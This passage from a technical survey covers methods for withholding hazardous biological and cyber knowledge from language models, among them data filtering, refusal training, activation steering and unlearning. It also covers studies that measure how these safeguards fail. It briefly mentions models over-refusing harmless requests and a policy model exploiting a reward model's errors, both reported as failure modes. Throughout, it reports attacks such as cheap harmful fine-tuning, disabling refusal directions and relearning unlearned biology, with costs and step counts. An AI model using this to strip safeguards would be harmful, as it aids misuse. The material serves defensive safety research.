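The most compute-intensive recovery used 24 exaFLOPs, which would take about 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost less than $80. Pretraining the same model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so recovery used at most 0.4 per cent as much compute. Predictions for a group of viral pathogens of concern recovered with even less, 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters.

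The researchers suggest that the computing needed for fine-tuning could become a real obstacle for much larger models, because it rose with size. Part of that rise comes from running a bigger model, since the largest uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the next one down. If both needed the same number of tokens, the largest would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is well within the measured range. Fine-tuning a model that uses a hundred times as much computing per token, on the same number of tokens, would still cost only about $8,000.

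The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning much better than the protein models did, possibly because the attacks differed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The protein researchers used up to 1.3 billion tokens of the sequences they had removed, and most such sequences are in public databases. An attacker restoring a protein model therefore doesn't have to gather specialist text, which may be the main obstacle to restoring a language model.

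The protein results also make it harder to tell suppression from removal by measuring how much training it takes to recover a capability. These models had never trained on the viral proteins, so the knowledge was absent. Adding it still took little training, because a model that already understands proteins in general has little left to learn about viral ones. Removal guarantees only that an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which may take very little training if the model is capable and the data is public.

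### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless parts

Siddiqui and colleagues considered the possibility that a model can infer missing knowledge from harmless facts. If it can, an attacker doesn't need the dangerous documents or have to train the model on them.

The protein researchers came close to testing this. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model, but the same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too. The gap between the two models was about 0.116 before either was fine-tuned and 0.091 after both were, so only about a fifth of it closed. Most of the filtered model's improvement was a general gain in predicting mutations, which any model would get, rather than a recovery of what the filter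 had removed.

Other results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* suggest that models can rebuild only a limited amount of what filtering removes. Removing only some virus families from the training data made the models worse mainly at those families. Neither training on the remaining viruses nor being good at viruses in general made up for the loss. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins stay stable. This is probably because stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, which a model can learn without seeing a virus, while function also depends on how a particular virus interacts with its host.

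The closed-book results in *Deep Ignorance* fit this pattern. The filtered models learned ordinary biology but still scored close to chance on the cloze questions, so they had not inferred the missing facts from the rest of the subject. However, the models were small and had no training in step-by-step reasoning, and many of the questions tested facts that nobody could deduce, such as the result of a particular experiment. Filtering ought to work best on such facts.

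Techniques that follow from general principles are harder to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example, though it is a poor test because it kept some knowledge from pretraining. Hacking techniques are also easier to rebuild than biological ones, because an agent can try thousands of ideas on a computer in the time a laboratory takes to try one. A stronger test would compare two large reasoning models, one trained on filtered data from the start and one on unfiltered data, with plenty of computing time per question for both. If the filtered model caught up on problems that can be solved from first principles but not on questions of fact, developers would know which capabilities are worth filtering for.

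## Training a model to refuse and steering its activations

A developer who can't keep dangerous knowledge out of a model can still train the model to withhold it. Most chat models are trained this way before release, which is why they refuse some requests.

### Demonstrations and preferences

The simplest method uses demonstrations. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model to make those refusals more probable. A model that saw only refusals would soon refuse everything, so the developer adds harmless requests with helpful answers. The training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

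*L* = *αL*<sub>harmful</sub> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sub>harmless</sub>

The first loss falls as the model gets better at refusing the harmful requests, and the second falls as it gets better at answering the harmless ones. A higher *α* makes the model more cautious.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that demonstrations require the developer to identify the unwanted behaviour in advance. The model must generalise to requests nobody thought of, and it can generalise too far. If nearly every training example that mentions a virus ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse questions about viruses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) addresses this over-refusal by replacing general-purpose harmless examples with harmless ones matched to the features that trigger refusals.

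Preference learning starts with people, or another model, choosing the better of two answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. A reward model may be wrong about situations its training data did not cover, and the main model can learn to exploit its errors.

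The results vary widely between released models. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 13 families of open models under attack, and gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the most resistant. Several models from mid-2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was over a year older. Models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 were less safe than the models it started from.

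### Reasoning over a written policy

With demonstrations and preferences, the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to models that reason in writing before they answer:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, the developer puts the relevant part of the written policy in the prompt and records the model's reasoning and answer.
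3. The developer deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, reasoning and answer. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it unaided.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

This method needs a clear policy and a model that reasons well enough to apply it, but no human-written answers. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

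Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a variant in which a reasoning model writes the training examples for a different, usually smaller model. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, and weak teachers seriously damaged their students. For example, a 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

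The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The students' activations were closer to those of the original model, before safety training, when they gave unsafe answers. Choosing whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by about 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge, which is a large loss for a general-purpose assistant.

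### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. For example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

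Their alternative judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general one without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both from 0 to 1. Detailed weapon instructions might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of zero. A flat refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.1, and a safe general explanation with *h* = 0.6 would earn 0.6.

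Multiplying the scores lets helpfulness make up for a small breach of policy. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the safe explanation. The reward is also calculated for one answer at a time, so it doesn't stop a user from combining acceptable answers to separate questions into a procedure.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal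 with safety advice a higher one. However, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the result. On requests about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30 per cent.

OpenAI used safe completions in GPT-5. The grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to the biological prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the change in safety training may explain only part of the difference.

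Flat refusals seem to be getting rarer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer stock refusals than their predecessors. Counting refusals is therefore now a worse way to measure safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they produced harmful text, because some of their answers were safe without being refusals.

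### How little training undoes a refusal

None of these methods is designed to remove the knowledge behind a harmful answer. The clearest evidence that the knowledge stays in the weights is that a small amount of further training gets the model to give harmful answers again.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own hardware. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers graded 5. The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts with each dataset.

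| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The attack with ten examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama-2. Ten examples can't supply the answers to hundreds of other harmful questions, so most of those answers must already have been in the models. Another set of ten examples, which had no harmful content and only trained the models to be obedient, raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to as much as 87 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 per cent for Llama-2.

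The Alpaca and Dolly results matter because a customer with no bad intentions might use similar data. Qi and colleagues limited the damage by mixing refusals into the training data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent before fine-tuning.

### Why the first words matter so much

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

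*p*(answer) = *p*(first token) × *p*(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product will be close to zero even if the second factor stays close to 1. Once a model reliably opens with "I cannot", training puts little pressure on the rest of the answer to change. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

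Several experiments supported this account. The researchers compared the predictions of safety-trained models and versions without safety training on harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. When the researchers started the answers of a Llama-2 model without safety training with an apology, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The safety-trained version produced harmful text 42 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57 per cent of the time when given the first 40.

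This also helps to explain why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly, since they only need to change the first few tokens of an answer. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and its predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Afterwards, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens produced a harmful answer 2.8 per cent of the time, and starting it with 40 did so 4.5 per cent of the time. The quality of ordinary answers barely fell. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the model answer harmful requests.

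The second remedy limited how far fine-tuning could shift the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this limit, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent without it. The limit helps a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but someone training a downloaded model can leave it out.

### What has changed since 2024

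Researchers can now make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preferences in stages. This suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO across the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding how to reply, which spreads the effect of the training over the whole assessment. The paper, published in October, still describes the safety training of current models in general as shallow.

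Harmful fine-tuning also still makes models less likely to refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to open with a refusal. The probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning to between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. A defence applied during the fine-tuning recovered 63 to 83 per cent of that drop.

The largest recent study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Data on general instructions and coding caused most of the increase. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent with low-rank adapters, and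 to as much as 84 per cent when the researchers trained all the weights. The same model kept refusing after training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions.

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it distinguishes them and answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model's activations and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models. This held for all 138 models, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation, compared with 87 per cent for the others.

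In these models, harmless fine-tuning seems to have left the recognition of harm in place and weakened its link to refusal. But a probe can show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. The near-perfect separation was also partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different sources. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and their conclusions about behaviour exclude models that reason before answering.

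*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar in the middle of answers. The further a model got into a harmful answer, the more clearly its activations showed the harm. This signal was strongest at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the answer's ordinary words.

Studies disagree about which harmless data can be used for fine-tuning without weakening refusals. In Cao and colleagues' study, the mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one of the eight models. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial damage from the same problem set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' study. Both studies used low-rank adapters, so the difference may come from training settings or from how they measured safety. Until someone resolves this, a company should test each fine-tuned model rather than assume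 that a narrow, harmless dataset has left its refusals intact.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes the activations instead of the weights, usually along a direction found from contrasting examples:

1. The developer runs the model on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers, and records its activations at one layer, normally at the last token.
2. The developer averages each set and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a vector **r** = mean(refused) − mean(answered).
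3. When the model is in use, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation **h** at that layer: **h**′ = **h** + *λ***r**.

The number *λ* sets the strength of the steering. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones, then **r** = (2, −1). With *λ* = 0.5, steering changes an activation of (1, 3) to (2, 2.5), which is closer to the average for refused prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes this form of steering as a way to make models reject malicious prompts. Researchers have linked refusal to a simple internal direction, which someone who has the weights can disable.

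If the software adds the refusal vector to every request, the model also refuses harmless questions. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) therefore uses a second vector, which might represent requests about weapons. The software adds the refusal vector only if the activation matches this condition vector closely enough to pass a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the model refuses questions about vaccines, and if it is too high, the software misses dangerous requests.

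Steering can also aim for a partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Developers can also steer a model through the features of a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. For each feature *f*, the autoencoder calculates a strength *z*<sub>f</sub>, which measures how active the feature is, and has a fixed direction **d**<sub>f</sub>. The developer sets the strength to a chosen value *α*, and the software changes the activation **x** to match:

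**x**′ = **x** + (*α* − *z*<sub>f</sub>)**d**<sub>f</sub>

A large *α* makes the model dwell on the subject, and *α* = 0 removes the feature's contribution. The equation has the same form as ordinary steering, except that the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is. The autoencoder finds its directions without labelled examples, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents, and a mislabelled feature will steer the model towards the wrong thing.

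### Steering compared with plain prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with telling the model what to do. They gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions and tried to make the answers include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer that makes no sense.

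Prompting scored best and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the simple difference between averages. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the features had been badly chosen. They matched features to subjects using the tags people had put on online forum posts, and tuned each feature's strength separately. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters but remained behind prompting. They also suggest that the comparison can seem unfair, since the model's developer had trained it to follow instructions.

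Both studies measured how well a method makes a model discuss something, whereas a safety control has to stop a model from discussing something while users try to get around it. Prompting's advantage over steering may not carry over to safety, because users can try to override a prompt's instructions with their own, and steering doesn't rely on instructions. The results are still a reason to doubt that steering gives finer control than simpler methods.

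Steering can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders and several other steering methods improved control but reduced general ability. Stronger steering brings out the chosen concept more reliably but also further disturbs whatever else the activation represents. The best strength differs between features, so a developer who wants to control many subjects has to tune and test each one.

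### Who each method binds

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so a downloaded open model can still refuse harmful requests without a company's filters, but only until the user fine-tunes it. When customers fine-tune a model through a company's service, the company can add examples of refusals to the training data or limit how much fine-tuning changes the first tokens of the model's responses.

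Steering works only while the operator runs the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out without fine-tuning. Customers who fine-tune through the operator's service can't switch it off, but their training may shift the activations it depends on. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that a condition measured at the end of the request would survive harmless fine-tuning better than one measured just before the answer. They left open whether that signal could be used to restore refusals.

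## Unlearning knowledge in a finished model

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further, using a forget set and a retain set. Refusal training and steering leave that knowledge in place.

### Retraining as the ideal

Ideally, unlearning would produce the model the developer would have had if the dangerous text had never been in the corpus. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this model the oracle. A developer can get one by filtering the corpus and retraining from scratch, but that means labelling all the data and paying for pretraining a second time. The unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the data.

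If an unlearned model lacks the knowledge, harmless fine-tuning should revive no more of it than the same fine-tuning does in the oracle. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports an experiment on image models in which training on the retain set alone brought back the forgotten material in most of the unlearned models but not in the retrained one.

### Making the text less probable

Gradient ascent, which DETER uses during pretraining, also works on a finished model. It minimises

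*L*<sub>GA</sub> = mean of log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)

where *x* is a text from the forget set, *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss never reaches a minimum, and the model's general abilities collapse if the training goes on too long. Gradient difference, a common variant, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to limit the damage.

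Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the pressure fade as the text becomes less probable. It adapts DPO by treating every text in the forget set as a rejected answer:

*L*<sub>NPO</sub> = −(2/*β*) × mean of log *σ*(−*β* log [*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)])

Here *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the original model, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by *w* = 2*σ*(*β* log [*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)]), where *β* sets how quickly *w* falls as the text becomes less probable. At the start the two probabilities are equal and *w* = 1. With *β* = 0.1, *w* falls to 0.24 once the text's log-probability has dropped by 20.

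### Scrambling the activations

RMU, the baseline in the earlier comparisons with SGTM, REX and DETER, changes the model's activations instead of its predictions. It adds two losses, *L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *αL*<sub>retain</sub>:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = mean of |**h** − *c***u**|² on the forget set

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = mean of |**h** − **h**<sub>0</sub>|² on the retain set

The vector **h** is the activation at one chosen layer, **h**<sub>0</sub> is the original model's activation there, and **u** is a fixed random direction. The number *c* sets how far training pushes the activation along **u** on hazardous text, and *α* sets how strongly it protects the model's other knowledge. After training, hazardous text gives the later layers input that has little to do with the text's content.

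Before Li and colleagues used a random direction, they subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it, and pushed the model towards the novice. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the dangerous knowledge, since harmless knowledge may use some of the same features.

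Circuit breaking is a similar method that changes a model's activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, without a specific target. For example, if the original activation was (3, 1), then (−1, 3) would work, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A circuit-broken model is supposed to answer a harmful request with meaningless text instead of declining as a refusal-trained model would.

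### One run of RMU

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used RMU to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

1. **Layer.** They trained only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32. Li and colleagues had found it enough to measure the loss at one layer and update that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.
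2. **Strength.** They set *c* to 20 and *α* to 90. A larger *c* disrupts hazardous text more, but makes it harder to keep ordinary text unaffected.
3. **Data.** The forget set was 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology papers, and the retain set was up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. No passage was longer than 512 tokens.
4. **Stopping point.** They saved the model eight times during training and kept the version with the best balance of forgetting and general ability.

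That balance was the fall in the WMDP score minus the loss in general ability, divided by the largest fall possible, so a perfect method would get 1. General ability was a weighted average of MMLU, another exam and a test of conversation. The conversation test counted for half because it showed whether the model could still write. RMU lowered the biology score from 70 to 26 per cent and general ability by 6 points, so its balance was (44 − 6)/(70 − 25) = 0.84.

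Gradient difference shows why the conversation test is needed. It lowered the biology score to exactly 25 per cent, but the model's conversation score also fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10, and the model often could not write fluently.

Li and colleagues' losses in introductory virology and computer security were easy to miss because they barely changed the MMLU average. RMU can do much more harm with other settings. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran RMU on Llama-3.1-8B until its biology score was near chance, and its MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent. Their retain set was ordinary biology text, the kind of closely related material that Li and colleagues had advised against, although other settings differed too.

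### Attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven other methods, saving eight versions of each model. Adding one model that other researchers had released gave them 65 to attack. Of their 11 attacks, five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table shows the best version from five of the methods, with the most successful attack of each type.

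| Method | Biology score | After prompt attack | After tampering | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

ELM trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains the model to resist simulated fine-tuning. The three methods not in the table ended at 64 or 65 per cent after tampering.

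Unlearning held up fairly well against prompts, which are all that most users of a hosted model can change. Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points under tampering. Tampering restored 70 per cent of what RMU had removed, 91 per cent of what circuit breaking had removed, and all of what ELM had removed. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

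These attacks used little fine-tuning, at most 16 steps and 128 examples according to the main text, though an appendix lists some runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology passages raised the score by more than 25 points.

The UK AI Security Institute also tried a prompt attack it had kept secret from the people who trained the models. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so a developer can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover. But all 65 came from the same Llama model, and other models may behave differently.

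A longer attack might teach the model facts instead of recovering facts still in its weights. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which nobody could guess from the first group. The model regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy. Since the attack had not supplied those answers, they must have survived the unlearning.

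### Recovery from unrelated text

Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made two 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities until they got none of the test questions right. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that also weakened refusals. When the facts had been unlearned by gradient ascent, accuracy rose to 17 per cent in the Llama model and 64 per cent in the Qwen model, compared with 92 and 79 per cent before unlearning. When they had been unlearned by RMU, it rose to 14 and 24 per cent.

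*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence form did more to revive unlearned knowledge than a related topic, which researchers had assumed mattered most. The model in the study had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The researchers tried to recover the ten names by training the model further on harmless questions, either about other facts such as where those same authors were born, or about what other authors were called. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while the questions about other authors' names quickly brought the forgotten names back.

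Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which training on relevant texts had seemed to revive unlearned knowledge better than training on irrelevant ones. The benchmark had used more training steps for the relevant texts. With equal steps, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler revived Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

Their remedy, paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, made the knowledge harder to recover and damaged the model less. But their main experiment used facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning can look more robust on such facts than on knowledge from pretraining, which is where a model learns virology.

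### Where the knowledge was

One explanation is that unlearning suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. Yang and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the answer's probability. Most of the change after unlearning came from neurons that had begun to make the answer less likely. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the neurons that supported the answer should have lost their influence. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that suppress the answer spurious unlearning neurons, and further training can easily disrupt them.

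*Representational Inertia* (2026) supports this account for RMU by moving layers between the original model and the unlearned one. Restoring only the original layer 6 raised the unlearned model's biology score to 63 per cent, and restoring only layer 7 raised it to 62 per cent. Most of the knowledge must therefore have still been usable in the layers that RMU had not changed. The restored layer might have contributed some knowledge, but removing a single direction from the unlearned model's activations also recovered part of the loss, and that direction was calculated without the original model.

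Xiao and colleagues explain why recovery is so fast. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and very little along thousands of others, the minor components. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that an attack reverses is

1 − exp(−*aσ*²*T*)

where *σ*² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of attack steps and *a* is a constant. If an attack reverses 95 per cent of the change in one direction, it reverses only 3 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their measurements fit the general pattern, with recovery often above 90 per cent in the dominant components.

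Neither account explains why filler text should work. A third account is that the same weights serve many texts, so an update made for one text alters the predictions for others. Yoon and colleagues found that questions with the same form as the forgotten ones pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten questions did. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea, but only for knowledge acquired in fine-tuning.

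The three accounts are compatible, since new suppressor neurons could act along the dominant components and a shared update could disable those neurons. Under all three, the unlearned model differs from the oracle. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no method that matched retraining without the forget set.

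### Flatter losses and minor components

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights have little effect on what the model has forgotten. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes from each update the directions that the forget set shares with general text. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the loss, so that unlearning targets the minor ones.

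They tested all three on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0 per cent on their biology questions. For some of the models, they used MLP Breaking, a method similar to circuit breaking that acts on the outputs of one part of each layer. The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design, with up to 100 passes through four-fifths of the forget set.

| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after attack |
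|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU, SAM | 51.9% | 27.2% | 49.0% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking, SAM | 57.5% | 21.8% | 48.5% |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

CIR, which other researchers had published in 2025, accounts for most of the improvement in MLP Breaking. MCU did little without it. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the final score by another 3.3 points, but the attack score uses only a fifth of the 144 biology questions, so each figure is based on about 29. On the cybersecurity questions, CIR with SAM ended at 28.5 per cent, better than the 31.6 per cent for CIR with MCU.

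Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Under this attack, the version with CIR and MCU reached only 28.0 per cent in biology. This is a useful stress test, though a real attacker who had the original model would use that model instead. The ordinary attack made many passes over a few hundred short sentences, far less material than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models.

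### Blocking the suppressors

Yang and colleagues' remedy, SSIUU, penalises any growth in a neuron's influence against the forgotten answer, so the model has to weaken the neurons that support that answer. To attack it, they fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. In the Llama model, accuracy returned to 15 per cent with SSIUU, compared with 48 per cent for gradient difference, the method it builds on, and 18 per cent for NPO. This is a fairly easy setting, because the models have 3 billion parameters and the facts are about celebrities.

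Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, go further with FDCU, which nearly freezes every weight that did not originally support the dangerous answer. It also protects weights that matter for general ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the WMDP biology score under attack rose only from 31.9 to 32.5 per cent with FDCU, compared with 33.5 to 35.2 with SSIUU and 32.4 to 33.4 with CIR, whose loss FDCU borrows.

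The attack was weak, however. It trained a small low-rank adapter for three passes over a fifth of the forget set. It recovered 15 points against gradient ascent, while Xiao and colleagues' attack recovered 40 against the same method on a similar model. A test this weak can't establish that FDCU, or any other method in the comparison, would withstand a determined attacker.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

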